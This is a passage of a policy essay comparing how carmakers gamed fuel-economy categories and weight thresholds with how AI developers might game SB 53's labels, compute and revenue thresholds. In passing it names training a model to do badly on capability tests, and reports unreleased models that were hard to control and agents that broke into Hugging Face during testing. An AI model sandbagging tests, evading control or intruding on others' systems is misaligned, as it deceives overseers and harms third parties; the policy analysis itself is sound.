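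Chrysler designed the PT Cruiser to fit a legal category, but there is no evidence that OpenAI designed GPT-4.1 to avoid a system card. The GPT-4.1 case shows that a developer can decide what the public learns about a model by choosing its label, but not that the developer would change the model to get that label.

Companies also use the word "frontier" to sell models. In its March 2026 release notes, OpenAI called GPT-5.4 "a single frontier model". The label may well be accurate for GPT-5.4 and inaccurate for GPT-4.1, but customers and regulators can't check it without a fixed test. SB 53 now defines the term legally by training compute, so a developer covered by the law can no longer decide for itself whether a model qualifies.

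### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 fixes the definition of "frontier" in law, but a dispute about another category arose a few weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, with a system card on 5 February 2026. The dispute was about which safeguards OpenAI's own safety framework required for the model, because SB 53 obliges large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Nobody disputed that the law covered the model.

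Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach the framework's "High" category for cybersecurity. The framework calls for special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards.

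OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It had written in the system card that the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in testing, and that its internal Safety Advisory Group had confirmed this. The company said it was therefore confident it had complied with SB 53.

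OpenAI conceded, however, that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and said the system card was meant to clarify it. It also said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was relying on substitute tests while it developed better ones. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led the world on benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so the company couldn't prove that the new one lacked long-range autonomy. The group added that OpenAI should have fixed any unclear wording before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

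The introduction to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) describes a model that can take on "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution". The model could still lack long-range autonomy if the framework's term means something more demanding, such as working for days with no human direction. To assess OpenAI's position, a reader would need to know what the company counts as long-range autonomy.

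OpenAI decided both what the "High" category required and that the model fell outside the part that needed extra safeguards. This is like a carmaker writing the definition of a light truck and then measuring its own vehicle against it. OpenAI may have been right on both points, and it explained its reasoning publicly on the day of release. But under this arrangement, outsiders would struggle to tell a self-serving decision from an honest one.

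The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. Without a ruling, other developers can't tell whether a company may clarify an ambiguous commitment in the same document that announces the release.

### New models and updates

SB 53 requires a transparency report for a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one, but does not define "substantially". Developers therefore have to first decide whether a change is substantial, and they can usually describe the same release either way.

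Someone could reasonably call GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 either new models or updates to a continuing product. OpenAI presented GPT-5.3-Codex as combining GPT-5.2-Codex's programming performance with GPT-5.2's reasoning and professional knowledge. A month later, it said GPT-5.4 incorporated GPT-5.3-Codex's programming abilities. Version numbers don't resolve the ambiguity, because they don't always follow release order. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-4.1 two months later.

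A new model may come with safeguards that the developer has already assessed. Whether the developer can rely on that assessment depends on the law's purpose. In the full GPT-5.3-Codex system card, OpenAI says that the model builds on protections already in place for its programming products, and it discusses the safety training specific to this model in a separate section. That approach is sensible if the law asks for a report on what has changed. If the law is meant to establish whether the product is safe, somebody also has to check that the old protections still work with a more capable model.

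Small updates can also add up to a large change. If a developer updated a model every week for 50 weeks and each update raised its score on a hacking test by 1 percent, the final score would be 64 percent higher than the first, though no single update would look substantial. A regulator can deal with this by comparing each version with the last one that went through a full assessment, instead of with last week's. The EU's Code of Practice takes a similar approach, normally requiring that a "safe reference model" has itself completed the whole risk process.

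The European Commission treats everything a developer does to its own model after pretraining as part of the same model's lifecycle, so a new name can't by itself create or remove a duty. The weakness of this approach is that two products with the same pretraining can differ widely in what they will do for a user, and grouping them depends on the developer keeping its report up to date.

### Previews and full releases

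Developers often release a model as a "preview" or an "experiment" before they call it finished. GPT-4.5, for example, was a "research preview", as VentureBeat notes. The label can usefully warn customers that the model may change or disappear, but it can also postpone safety reporting. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an experimental model in March 2025 and published its model card, Google's version of a system card, about three weeks later. Google said that the release was experimental and the documentation would follow.

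People can misuse an experimental model as easily as a finished one, so a preview for the general public should have the same safety report as a full release. A preview for a few vetted organisations is different, because the choice of users is a safeguard. For that reason, Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview was less dangerous than a public release would have been, whatever the company called it.

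SB 53 mostly gets this right, because its definition of deployment also covers previews. But it excludes access whose primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, an exception that is necessary because outside testers need access before a release. A developer could stretch this exception by inviting thousands of customers to "evaluate" a model that they were using for their work. Whether the exception applied would then depend on the purpose of the access, which is harder to verify than the number of people who have it.

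### Why per-model rules have the same problem

Chrysler used the PT Cruiser to raise a fleet average, with removable seats that let it count as a truck. The incentive to classify it that way came from trucks having a weaker standard than cars. If both had faced one standard in a single fleet, Chrysler would have gained nothing under CAFE by changing the label, even though it would still have been judged on an average.

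Carmakers would have had a stronger reason to reclassify vehicles if each one had to meet its category's standard, with no averaging across the fleet. Suppose every car had to reach 27.5 mpg and every truck 20.7. A wagon that got 24 mpg could be sold legally only as a truck. Under a fleet average, its maker could keep calling it a car and make up the difference by selling more efficient cars. Under the per-vehicle rule, the maker would have to improve the wagon, reclassify it or give up selling it.

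Averaging does make the consequences of reclassification worse. In the earlier example, the 24-mpg wagons let the firm's other trucks fall to about 20.1 mpg. With a standard for each vehicle, reclassifying the wagon would weaken the rule for the wagon only. Similarly, an AI developer that relabeled one model under a per-model rule would escape some duties for that model but wouldn't gain permission to make another model more dangerous.

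The few cases from AI support the same conclusion. OpenAI and Google decided on safety documents one model at a time, and SB 53 does not average across models, yet disputes about labels still arose. In none of these cases did a developer redesign a model to fit a category, as carmakers did with vehicles. That may be because the consequences have been small. A system card costs a large developer little compared with the model, and SB 53 lets a company write its own framework. Redesign would become much more likely if a label decided whether a developer could sell a model.

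Such a redesign could take little work. If a law required stronger safeguards for any AI agent that can work unattended for more than eight hours, a developer could end each session after seven hours and 50 minutes and let the customer's software start the next one. The agent would do the same work with the same risks, but the session limit would qualify it for the weaker rule, as removable seats did for the PT Cruiser. A test of how much damage the agent could do over a week, with whatever software a customer might add, would be harder to get around.

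Getting rid of categories would cause other problems. A pickup that carries building materials needs more fuel than a small car, and a translation model doesn't need the same biological-weapons tests as the world's most capable model. A legislature that wants different rules for different products has to accept some reclassification and try to limit it. It can base the categories on features that are hard to fake and give the final decision to someone other than the developer. It can also keep the requirements for neighbouring categories similar, so that developers gain less by reclassifying a product.

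The regulator also must be able to change a definition when companies find a way around it. Two-row vehicles with removable seats could count as trucks until 2012, more than a decade after the PT Cruiser went on sale. In 2025, NHTSA proposed replacing the current definition, which will stay in use until 2030. Carmakers have a good case for that much notice because they plan factories and vehicles years ahead. AI developers need much less notice because they can revise a report or a safeguard in weeks. But they can also redesign a product long before a regulator finishes a normal rulemaking.

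In the meantime, a regulator could require developers to file a short explanation whenever they decide that a release isn't a frontier model, isn't substantially modified or isn't a deployment. It would include the test results or other figures behind the decision. For GPT-4.1, the public got only a one-sentence answer to a reporter's question. Filing would take little effort and would give the regulator a record of the borderline cases before one of them went wrong.

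## Standards that vary with a product's size or power

US fuel-economy targets fall as a vehicle's footprint (its wheelbase multiplied by its track width, or roughly the area between the four tyres) rises, so carmakers gain from making vehicles bigger. Economists call this an attribute-based standard because its strictness depends on a feature that the law isn't trying to change. AI laws are similar when their duties depend on a model's training compute or a company's revenue, and a developer can sometimes change those numbers without making anything safer.

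### Why targets came to depend on size

For decades, every carmaker's cars had to reach the same average fuel economy, and the easiest way to raise that average was to sell smaller, lighter cars. NHTSA says that strict early standards led carmakers to do this, and that people in the smaller cars faced a higher risk of injury or death in a crash. A footprint target removes much of the reward for shrinking a car, because smaller cars have to meet a tougher target. Moore (2011), in *CAFE standards create profit incentive for larger vehicles*, explains that the 2006 formula was meant to prevent an influx of small vehicles, though not necessarily to encourage large ones.

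The safety argument covers only the people inside the car. Ito and Sallee (2014) point out in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* that a larger car protects them but is more dangerous to everyone outside. They cite a study that found US footprint standards roughly neutral for safety overall.

Size-based targets also spread the cost of compliance more evenly. A large Honda Accord would need a much bigger improvement than a smaller Volkswagen Jetta to meet one flat standard, but the two cars need about the same improvement under footprint targets.

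Some people suspect that the United States based its targets on footprint rather than weight to help Detroit's carmakers, which sell many large vehicles. *Bad policy ideas that refuse to die*, from the clean-transport research group ICCT, rejects this claim. But Kiso found in his simulation that footprint targets do favour firms that sell relatively large vehicles.

### The reward for adding size

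Suppose a vehicle has footprint a, fuel economy e and fuel-economy target T(a), and a credit for one mile per gallon on one vehicle is worth λ to the firm. The vehicle then adds λ(e − T(a)) to the value of the firm's credits, which is a loss if e is below the target. If the firm makes the vehicle slightly larger without changing e, that value changes by −λT′(a) per unit of added footprint, where T′(a) is the slope of the target curve. The target falls as footprint rises, so T′(a) is negative and enlarging the vehicle increases the value of the firm's credits.

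For example, if the target falls by 0.5 mpg per square foot and λ is $500 per mpg, each extra square foot earns the firm $250. This is close to the real figure for 2022, when ten extra square feet earned about $2,700. The firm should keep enlarging the vehicle until the next square foot would cost $250 more to build than buyers would pay for it.

A bigger car normally burns more fuel, which offsets some of the reward. If each extra square foot lowers the car's own fuel economy by 0.3 mpg, the firm gains only 0.2 mpg of credit, worth $100, whereas under a flat standard it would lose $150. If the target fell by exactly 0.3 mpg per square foot, the firm would neither gain nor lose credits by changing the car's size, so it would have no reason to shrink its cars, as the designers of footprint targets wanted. But it would also pay nothing for the extra fuel that larger cars burn.

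Regulators in the United States and Japan fit their curves to the sizes and fuel economy of vehicles already on sale. Ito and Sallee show that the resulting slope is best only under special conditions, including that carmakers can't change vehicle size in response. When they can, the waste grows roughly with the square of the reward for size, so doubling the slope roughly quadruples the waste. Tightening the whole standard also increases the waste, because it raises λ. With a zero penalty, as under CAFE since 2025, λ is close to zero and the curve gives almost no reward for size.

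The curve may also change. Gibson Dunn's *NHTSA Proposes Overhaul of Fuel Economy Standards* explains that the agency had last calculated the relationship between footprint and fuel economy for model year 2008, and that its 2025 proposal to update the curve could alter the incentive to build larger vehicles. A flatter curve would reduce that incentive but restore some of the earlier incentive to make cars smaller.

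### Slopes and steps

Japan's fuel-economy targets fall in steps as a car's weight increases. Under the standard that applied until 2010, the target was 13 kilometres per litre for a car weighing 1,510 kilograms and 10.5 for one weighing 1,520.

When the target eases smoothly with size, a carmaker gains a little from each unit of size it adds to any vehicle. If the target instead drops in a step from T₁ to T₂, the carmaker gains λ(T₁ − T₂) when a vehicle reaches the threshold, and further weight brings nothing unless the vehicle can reach the next threshold. The carmaker therefore has a strong reason to add 10 kilograms to a car that is 10 kilograms below the threshold, but if the car is 200 kilograms below, the extra weight may cost more than the easier target is worth. Vehicles should therefore bunch at the threshold or just beyond it.

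Steps also make the response easier to detect. A spike in the number of cars at exactly 1,520 kilograms is hard to explain any other way. Under a smooth slope, all cars might get a little larger, and researchers would have to estimate how large they would have been under a different rule.

### A simulation of American carmakers

Whitefoot and Skerlos (2012), in *Design incentives to increase vehicle size*, made such an estimate for the US footprint standards. Their simulation covered 473 vehicles. In it, carmakers could change a vehicle's size and price, add fuel-saving technology, and give up acceleration for better fuel economy. They repeated the simulation with a wide range of assumptions about how much buyers cared about size and acceleration.

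The average vehicle grew by 2 to 32 percent, or about 1 to 16 square feet, which lowered fuel economy by 1 to 4 mpg. Carbon dioxide emissions from one year's vehicles were 5 to 15 percent higher than if sizes had not changed. The incentive to increase size was stronger for light trucks than for cars. It disappeared only when buyers cared very little about size and a great deal about acceleration.

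The top of the range is hard to believe as a forecast, since 16 square feet is more than the difference between a Honda CR-V and a Range Rover. Skerlos told Moore that the answer was "probably somewhere in the middle". The average footprint of new vehicles grew by about 4 percent between 2011 and 2022, partly because buyers switched from cars to trucks. The simulation seems to have got the direction right, but most of its range was too high.

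### What carmakers did in Japan

Ito and Sallee had data on every new vehicle model sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013, about 1,100 to 1,700 versions a year. They counted the versions in each 10-kilogram weight band and fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bands at the thresholds. The curve estimated how many versions each band would have had without the thresholds. Where a band at a threshold had more versions than the curve predicted, they assumed the extra versions came from the weight class just below, and adjusted the curve to keep the total the same.

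At 1,520 kilograms there were almost four times as many versions as the curve predicted, and at 2,020 kilograms more than eight times as many. When the government introduced new thresholds in 2009, the spikes moved to the new weights. This shift is the most convincing part of the study, because buyers had no reason to suddenly prefer cars of exactly those weights.

The researchers estimate that carmakers added an average of 110 kilograms to about 10 percent of vehicles. They counted versions rather than sales, so the share of cars on the road could be higher or lower.

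Ito and Sallee made what they call a back-of-the-envelope estimate of the cost to society, counting only crashes and leaving out the extra fuel. Earlier research had linked an extra 1,000 pounds of vehicle weight to a 0.09 percentage point rise in the chance that a vehicle is involved in a death. An extra 110 kilograms would therefore raise that chance by about 0.02 percentage points. Valuing each life at $9.3 million puts the cost at about $2,000 per affected car. If 10 percent of the 5 million cars sold each year are affected, the total is about $1 billion a year, or roughly 100 extra deaths over the lifetime of each year's cars.

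A subsidy Japan introduced in 2009 provides another test. Buyers received about $1,000 for a car that met the new standard for its weight. Ito and Sallee matched 675 models sold in both 2008 and 2012 and found that most of the ordinary cars that newly qualified had gained both weight and fuel economy. For very small "kei" cars, the target hardly changed with weight, and most of those that qualified had become more efficient and slightly lighter. This difference is what the theory predicts, though the comparison isn't perfect because kei buyers may care more about fuel.

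### When a size-based target is still worth having

Ito and Sallee then used these redesigns to estimate what it costs to change a car's weight and fuel economy, and simulated three rules that all cut average fuel consumption by about 10 percent:

| Rule | Average cost per car | Average weight added |
|---|---|---|
| Every car meets a target that depends on its weight | $1,843 | 33 kg |
| Every car meets the same target, with no trading | $3,590 | None |
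| One target for all cars, with credit trading | $731 | None |

Weight-based targets were far cheaper than making every car meet one flat target, even though added weight accounted for about 30 percent of their cost. Trading was cheaper still and did not reward added weight. A second version of the model roughly doubled the costs but left their ratios similar.

Varying a target by size is most useful when every product must meet the standard on its own. If firms can average across their products and trade credits, a regulator can set a flat target and avoid the side effect of varying it. Averaging and trading would be possible for AI's electricity use, but not for help with biological weapons, where one model's safety can't offset another's danger. A legislature that sets a minimum standard for every model will probably want lighter duties for weaker models, and will then have to choose an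 attribute that distinguishes them from stronger ones.

### The tax cuts for efficient cars

*Unintended Consequences of Japan's Eco-Car Policies* (Okajima, Okajima and colleagues, 2026) examines how weight thresholds in fuel-economy targets affected car sales from 2005 to 2021. Buyers paid less tax on cars that beat the target for their weight by a large enough margin. A full exemption was typically worth 50,000 to 100,000 yen over three years. According to the paper, adding 10 kilograms to a car lowered its fuel economy by only 0.1 to 0.2 kilometres per litre, while crossing a threshold lowered its target by at least 0.5 and often by 1 to 3.

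Car models that crossed a weight threshold after a new standard gained about 31 percent in relative market share. The estimate fell to about 16 percent when the researchers compared each model only with itself over time. They calculate that the added weight led to about 103,000 extra sales of these models and only about 3,700 fewer sales of others. They also calculate that the extra cars emitted about 133,000 tons of carbon dioxide.

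The evidence that carmakers crossed the thresholds on purpose is stronger than the evidence about sales. The model already controls for whether a car qualified for the tax cut, so it is unclear why buyers would want the heavier version so much more. Some of these cars may have sold better because they were newly redesigned. Okajima and colleagues call their emissions figure an upper bound, because buyers might otherwise have kept driving older, dirtier cars. But their formula appears to count only one year of driving for each extra car, which would make the figure too low.

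The paper's conclusion that the manipulation made society worse off also conflicts with its own estimates, which put the gain to consumers at about 465 billion yen and the climate damage at no more than about 3 billion. The gain would be far greater even if the damage were ten times as large. The paper does show that a threshold can defeat a rule's purpose without doing much harm overall.

The problem also shrank over time. Fewer models crossed weight thresholds under the 2015 and 2020 standards, and those that did gained less from it. Okajima and colleagues think one reason is that hybrids gave carmakers a better way to meet the targets. If so, carmakers mostly added weight when real improvements were hard to make, and an AI rule would be easiest to game before developers have good safeguards.

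### Why Kiso found little effect

Kiso found that footprint targets had little effect on petrol use across the American market. Carmakers in his simulation could change only a vehicle's price and fuel economy, not its size, so the average footprint could rise only if buyers switched to larger models. Whitefoot and Skerlos let carmakers redesign their vehicles, which may explain why the two studies seem to contradict each other.

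The two results therefore describe different stages. Soon after a size-based standard begins, carmakers can mainly adjust the prices and equipment of cars they already make, and Kiso's result suggests that this has little effect on total fuel use. Over several years they can also redesign their cars, but Kiso's result can't show that they won't make them larger, because his model didn't include that option.

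An AI developer can redesign its products much faster than a carmaker can. It chooses how much training compute to use for each new model, and it can release a smaller version within months. A prediction based only on current models would therefore become outdated sooner than a similar prediction about cars.

### Staying below a compute threshold

AI developers have the opposite incentive from carmakers, because standards get stricter as a model's training compute increases but weaker as a car gets larger. A developer near a compute threshold therefore has a reason to stay just below it.

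That reason is stronger when the developer has less to cut. Suppose a law imposes $5 million of extra work on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer planning a run of 1.05 × 10²⁶ could avoid the requirement by cutting the run by about 5 percent, which would hardly affect the model's performance. A developer planning 5 × 10²⁶ would have to give up four-fifths of its compute, and no serious competitor would do that to save $5 million. As with Japan's weight steps, most of the changes should be to products already close to the threshold.

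Lawmakers use training compute, unlike footprint, as a rough guide to danger. If a developer trains a smaller model to avoid the law and the model is less capable, the public may be safer. The threshold fails when the developer cuts training compute without reducing capability.

Distillation can keep a model below a computing threshold. A small model trained on a large model's answers needs much less training because those answers already contain good solutions. If the large model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and the small one 2 × 10²⁵, the small one would be far below a threshold of 10²⁶, unless the law also counted the computing used to produce the answers. A company that trained both would still come under a law like California's because of the large model, but a company that trained only the small one, on a competitor's outputs, might not.

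A developer can also use more computing power when the model runs. Suppose a model finds a working attack on a piece of software 20 percent of the time. If the user makes ten independent attempts and can check whether each one worked, the chance of finding a working attack rises to about 89 percent (1 − 0.8¹⁰), even though the weights and training compute haven't changed. Repeated attempts help much less when nobody can easily check the answer, as with a plan for a biological experiment, or when the model makes the same mistake every time.

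Ball and Ramakrishnan judged in 2025 that computing at the time of use, together with the reasoning methods that rely on it, was likely to contribute as much to frontier capabilities as training compute. They also point out that the distinction between the two could break down if models start to learn continuously after release. In that case, a law that counted all the computing used to run a model would eventually cover almost any popular product, but under a law that didn't count it, a model could keep improving after release without ever reaching the compute threshold.

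### How strong the evidence from AI is

Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that developers may have an incentive to keep models just below a compute threshold. They expect regulators to respond by auditing training practices, which would heavily burden both regulators and developers without making anyone safer. They offer this as a prediction, not as an account of something a developer has done.

Small, capable models such as o1-mini are cheaper to run and faster to use than larger ones, so OpenAI would have had good reasons to build them even if no law had mentioned compute. Their existence therefore doesn't show that the company was trying to avoid a threshold.

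The method that worked in Japan would be difficult to use for frontier AI models. Ito and Sallee had data on over a thousand car versions a year, each with a published weight, and could see the spikes move when the thresholds changed. There are far fewer of these models, and outsiders often don't know how much compute went into them. A regulator could collect this data by requiring developers to report the compute of every model above, for example, a tenth of the threshold. A cluster of models just below the threshold, at 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations, would then be easy to see, especially if it moved when the threshold did.

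For now, the prediction that AI developers will respond to thresholds is based mostly on how other industries have responded and on the developers' incentives. Those incentives are still fairly weak because the laws in force mainly require reports and policies.

### Revenue and spending thresholds

Many laws exempt small firms, and Ito and Sallee's review of earlier research finds mixed evidence on whether firms limit their size to qualify. One study found that livestock businesses shrank their operations to stay under a federal regulatory threshold. Another found suggestive evidence that companies shrank to avoid US securities rules. But a study of the Clean Air Act, which exempts small firms from some limits, found no evidence that firms changed their size to avoid regulation.

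Staying small is expensive for a fast-growing AI company. A developer that could double its $300 million revenue next year would have to give up at least $100 million in sales to stay below California's $500 million threshold. This would make sense only if the duties cost nearly as much as the profit on those sales.

Changing the accounts is much cheaper. A developer could send December's bills in January, or record only its own share of sales made through a cloud company instead of the full price. Because California looks at the previous year's revenue, this could delay the heavier duties for a year, though a company whose revenue kept doubling would soon pass the threshold either way. A year may still be long enough to release several models. A developer could similarly stay under a spending threshold by recording research costs as overhead.

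### Which attributes are costly to distort

A good attribute is one that a developer can't change cheaply unless it also reduces the risk. Weight was a poor choice by this test, because carmakers could add it with insulation, structural reinforcement or minor equipment, as Okajima and colleagues describe. Footprint is harder to change, since the carmaker has to move the wheels. The attributes that AI laws use, or could use, differ in the same way:

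| Attribute | A cheap way to stay below the threshold | Would the risk fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Trim a run that is close to the threshold, or distil a smaller model | Only if the model becomes less capable |
| Computing at the time of use | Set a low default and let customers run many copies | Only if customers can't get around the limit |
| Number of users | Count each business customer as one user | No |
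| Revenue | Delay billing or change how partner sales are counted | No |
| Research spending | Record research as overhead | No |
| Tested capability | Train the model to do badly on the test | Only if the model really loses the ability |

Tested capability is the best of these attributes in principle, because a developer that really removes a dangerous ability has achieved the law's purpose. But it is the easiest for a developer to misrepresent, by choosing weak tests, so an outside evaluator needs to do the testing. Training compute and spending are poorer guides to risk, though a developer at the frontier can't reduce either very far without falling behind its competitors.

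The position of the threshold also affects how much developers game it. If the leading developers spend billions of dollars a year on research and everyone else spends less than $200 million, no developer would be close enough to a $700 million threshold to gain by adjusting its accounts. Such gaps can close quickly in AI, so the legislature would have to let a regulator move the threshold.

A law that uses two thresholds can be easier or harder to avoid, depending on whether it covers companies that meet both or either. California applies its heaviest duties to companies that have both a frontier model and more than $500 million in revenue, so a developer can avoid them by staying below whichever threshold is easier. If meeting either condition were enough, a developer would have to stay below both. But the law would then cover more companies, including some that present little risk, such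 as a large software firm that trains only small models.

### Whether a portfolio-wide rule removes the problem

A rule that covers all of a developer's models can remove the incentive to trim a particular training run. If a law applies to a company because of its research spending and covers every model the company has, the company gains nothing by keeping one model at 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations or by replacing a large model with several smaller ones.

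The safety framework in California's law covers only models above the compute threshold, so a large developer can keep a model out of the framework by training it with less compute, even though the company remains covered. A portfolio rule prevents this only if it also covers models below the threshold.

A company-wide rule also creates a larger jump in costs at its threshold. Suppose a developer has ten models, and the duties cost $5 million for each. Under a per-model rule, it could save $5 million by trimming one model to below the threshold. Under a company-wide rule that covered all ten, it would face the whole $50 million as soon as its spending crossed the threshold. A company just below the threshold would have a much stronger reason to stay there, while the largest developers would have no realistic way to avoid the rule. This is probably a good tradeoff for catastrophic risk, as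 long as the most dangerous models come from the largest developers.

A legislature can make the step smaller by phasing in duties as a company grows, as the July version of the FRONTIER Act did. Japan's experience gives this idea some support. When the government replaced its wide weight classes with narrower ones in 2009, Ito and Sallee's estimates of the added weight fell at most thresholds, although their method alone would have produced part of that fall. A legislature can easily phase in requirements such as the number of outside tests or the frequency of reports, but not the protection of a dangerous model's weights from theft, because the damage a thief could do with them doesn't depend on the company's size.

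## Risk that moves outside the counted portfolio

Leakage is harm that moves to products or firms a rule doesn't count. If a rule cuts the harm it counts by 100 units but causes uncounted harm to rise by 30, the leakage is 30 percent and the public gains only 70 units. Reclassifying a car isn't leakage, because the car still counts toward some fleet, even if that fleet has a weaker standard. Economists have estimated leakage for cars. Nobody has estimated it for AI, but AI developers have at least as many places where risk could go uncounted.

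### Vehicles too heavy to count

Before 2011, the US fuel-economy programme, CAFE, exempted any vehicle with a weight rating above 8,500 pounds (about 3,900 kilograms), according to the US government's *Which Vehicles Are Tested*. That included big work pickups such as the Ford F-250, but also the heavier version of the Chevrolet Suburban, an SUV. Carmakers didn't even have to test these vehicles' fuel economy.

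Suppose a firm made 90,000 trucks that got 22 mpg and 10,000 heavy SUVs that got 13 mpg. Together they would average 20.6 mpg, just below the 1996–2004 light-truck standard of 20.7. But the heavy SUVs were exempt, so the firm's official average would be 22 mpg. It could then let its other trucks fall to 20.7 mpg and still comply, though its vehicles would burn more fuel.

NHTSA's 2006 rule *Average Fuel Economy Standards for Light Trucks Model Years 2008-2011* extended the programme to SUVs and passenger vans rated below 10,000 pounds from model year 2011, more than 30 years after the first standards. Cargo vans above 8,500 pounds are still exempt, as are pickups above that weight with a bed at least six feet long. Many buyers need a heavy truck for work, so the exemption doesn't prove that carmakers made vehicles heavier to escape the average.

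### Cars that stay on the road longer

CAFE applies only to new vehicles, but 94 percent of the vehicles on American roads are more than a year old. When stricter standards make new cars more expensive, some people buy used ones instead. Used cars then become more valuable, so their owners repair some that they would otherwise have scrapped.

Jacobsen and van Benthem (2015), in *Vehicle Scrappage and Gasoline Policy*, estimated the size of this effect from US registrations and used-car prices between 1999 and 2009. Because a third factor such as mechanics' wages might affect both prices and scrapping, they used changes in the petrol price, which shift the value of efficient used cars relative to inefficient ones. They found that a 1 percent rise in a car's value lowers its scrappage rate by about 0.7 percent.

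In their data, owners scrapped about 10.3 percent of 15-year-old vehicles each year, and a vehicle of that age was worth about $2,700. If its value rose by 5 percent, the scrap rate would fall to about 9.9 percent, and roughly 3,600 more out of every million such vehicles would survive the year.

These surviving cars burn more fuel than the average car. Carmakers meet a stricter standard partly by selling fewer large vehicles that use a lot of fuel, so people who want one have to look for it second-hand. Using a simplified model of the American fleet, Jacobsen and van Benthem found that 13 to 16 percent of the fuel savings expected from a standard are lost because used cars stay on the road longer.

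### Strict states and thirstier cars elsewhere

A fleet average can also cause leakage between places. Suppose a carmaker sells 40,000 cars in states with strict rules and 60,000 in the rest of the country. The national standard is an average of 25 mpg, or 4 gallons per 100 miles, and every car meets it exactly. If each car travels 100 miles, the fleet burns 400,000 gallons.

The strict states then require their cars to use only 3.4 gallons per 100 miles. The carmaker complies, and those 40,000 cars now burn 136,000 gallons instead of 160,000. But its national average is now better than the law requires, so it can sell less efficient cars in the other states. If those use 4.4 gallons per 100 miles, they burn 264,000 gallons, and the total is 400,000 again. The firm has met both rules but saved no fuel, so the leakage is 100 percent.

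This can't happen if every car has to meet the national standard by itself. The 60,000 cars in the other states would have to stay at 4 gallons, and the fleet would burn 376,000 gallons, 6 percent less than before.

Goulder, Jacobsen and van Benthem (2009), in *Unintended Consequences from Nested State & Federal Regulations*, simulated this for limits on greenhouse gases per mile that 14 states planned to introduce from 2009. In the first year, extra fuel burned by new cars in other states offset about 71 percent of the savings, and used cars offset another 9 percent. The total offset stayed above 70 percent until 2020. It was below 100 percent partly because some carmakers already beat the federal standard, so they gained no extra room under it, and others had to cut prices to sell more large cars in the remaining states.

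Better technology hardly helped. Some fuel-saving inventions that carmakers developed for the strict states also improved cars elsewhere, but this made the national average easier to meet, so firms sold more large vehicles. The later journal version, *Unintended consequences from nested state and federal regulations* (2012), estimates that leakage roughly doubles the cost of each ton of emissions avoided.

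These are predictions. In May 2009 the states agreed to halt their plan in return for tighter federal standards, which largely avoided the problem. Linn and McConnell reached a similar conclusion about later policies in *The Role of State Policies under Federal Light-Duty Vehicle Greenhouse Gas Emissions Standards* (2017), finding that state rules aimed only at new cars' emissions were unlikely to lower national emissions in the short run, mainly because of how they interact with federal rules.

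No AI law uses an average, so developers can't yet exploit this. But if the federal government limited the average risk of a developer's products and California required stronger filters for users in the state, the developer could weaken its filters elsewhere and keep the same average. Californians might gain nothing, because filters on Californian accounts would not protect them from an epidemic someone started with an account in Nevada. The three federal bills now pending would leave stronger state laws in place, but those laws would be much less useful if the federal rule were an average.

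### Models that never leave the company

A safety rule that takes effect when a developer releases a model does not cover models used only internally. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026, Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* suggested that companies might begin routinely withholding their best models. By November, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to do so.

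For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and many employees no longer believed the unreleased ones could be released safely. They also said the models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

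One proposal was to stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Anthropic said its responsibility starts in training and includes its own use of models. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

A break-in earlier in the year supports Anthropic's point. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that, during testing, OpenAI's agents broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Mills attributes the break-in to unreleased models. A rule that applied only from release would not yet have covered them, even though another company had already been harmed.

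Internal models also do a lot of work. Anthropic's internal Model 2, for example, is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company uses both models heavily for coding, agentic tasks, and generating data. If Anthropic trains later models on that data, a flaw in Model 2 could reach customers through a product with a different name. Yet according to The Next Web, Model 2 had not been through Anthropic's full set of pre-release tests.

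Keeping a model inside the company removes some risk, because the public can't misuse it. Suppose a model would have a 1 percent yearly risk of causing a severe harm if released, of which 0.8 points come from misuse by customers and 0.2 from theft or loss of control. If the company keeps the model internal but uses it more heavily, the risk from theft or loss of control might rise to 0.4 points. A regulator who counted only released models would record a fall from 1 percent to zero, but the real risk would fall only to 0.4 percent, so the leakage would be 40 percent. If the model were safe from misuse but hard to control, leakage could exceed 100 percent.

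So far, there is no good evidence that regulation keeps these models internal. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release, and that Model 2 is one of them. The employees who spoke to Mills were worried about safety rather than paperwork. But a law that made release much more expensive and left internal use alone would give developers a financial reason to keep models internal, on top of the reasons they already have. California's SB 53 partly avoids this by requiring large developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use.

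### Models for selected customers

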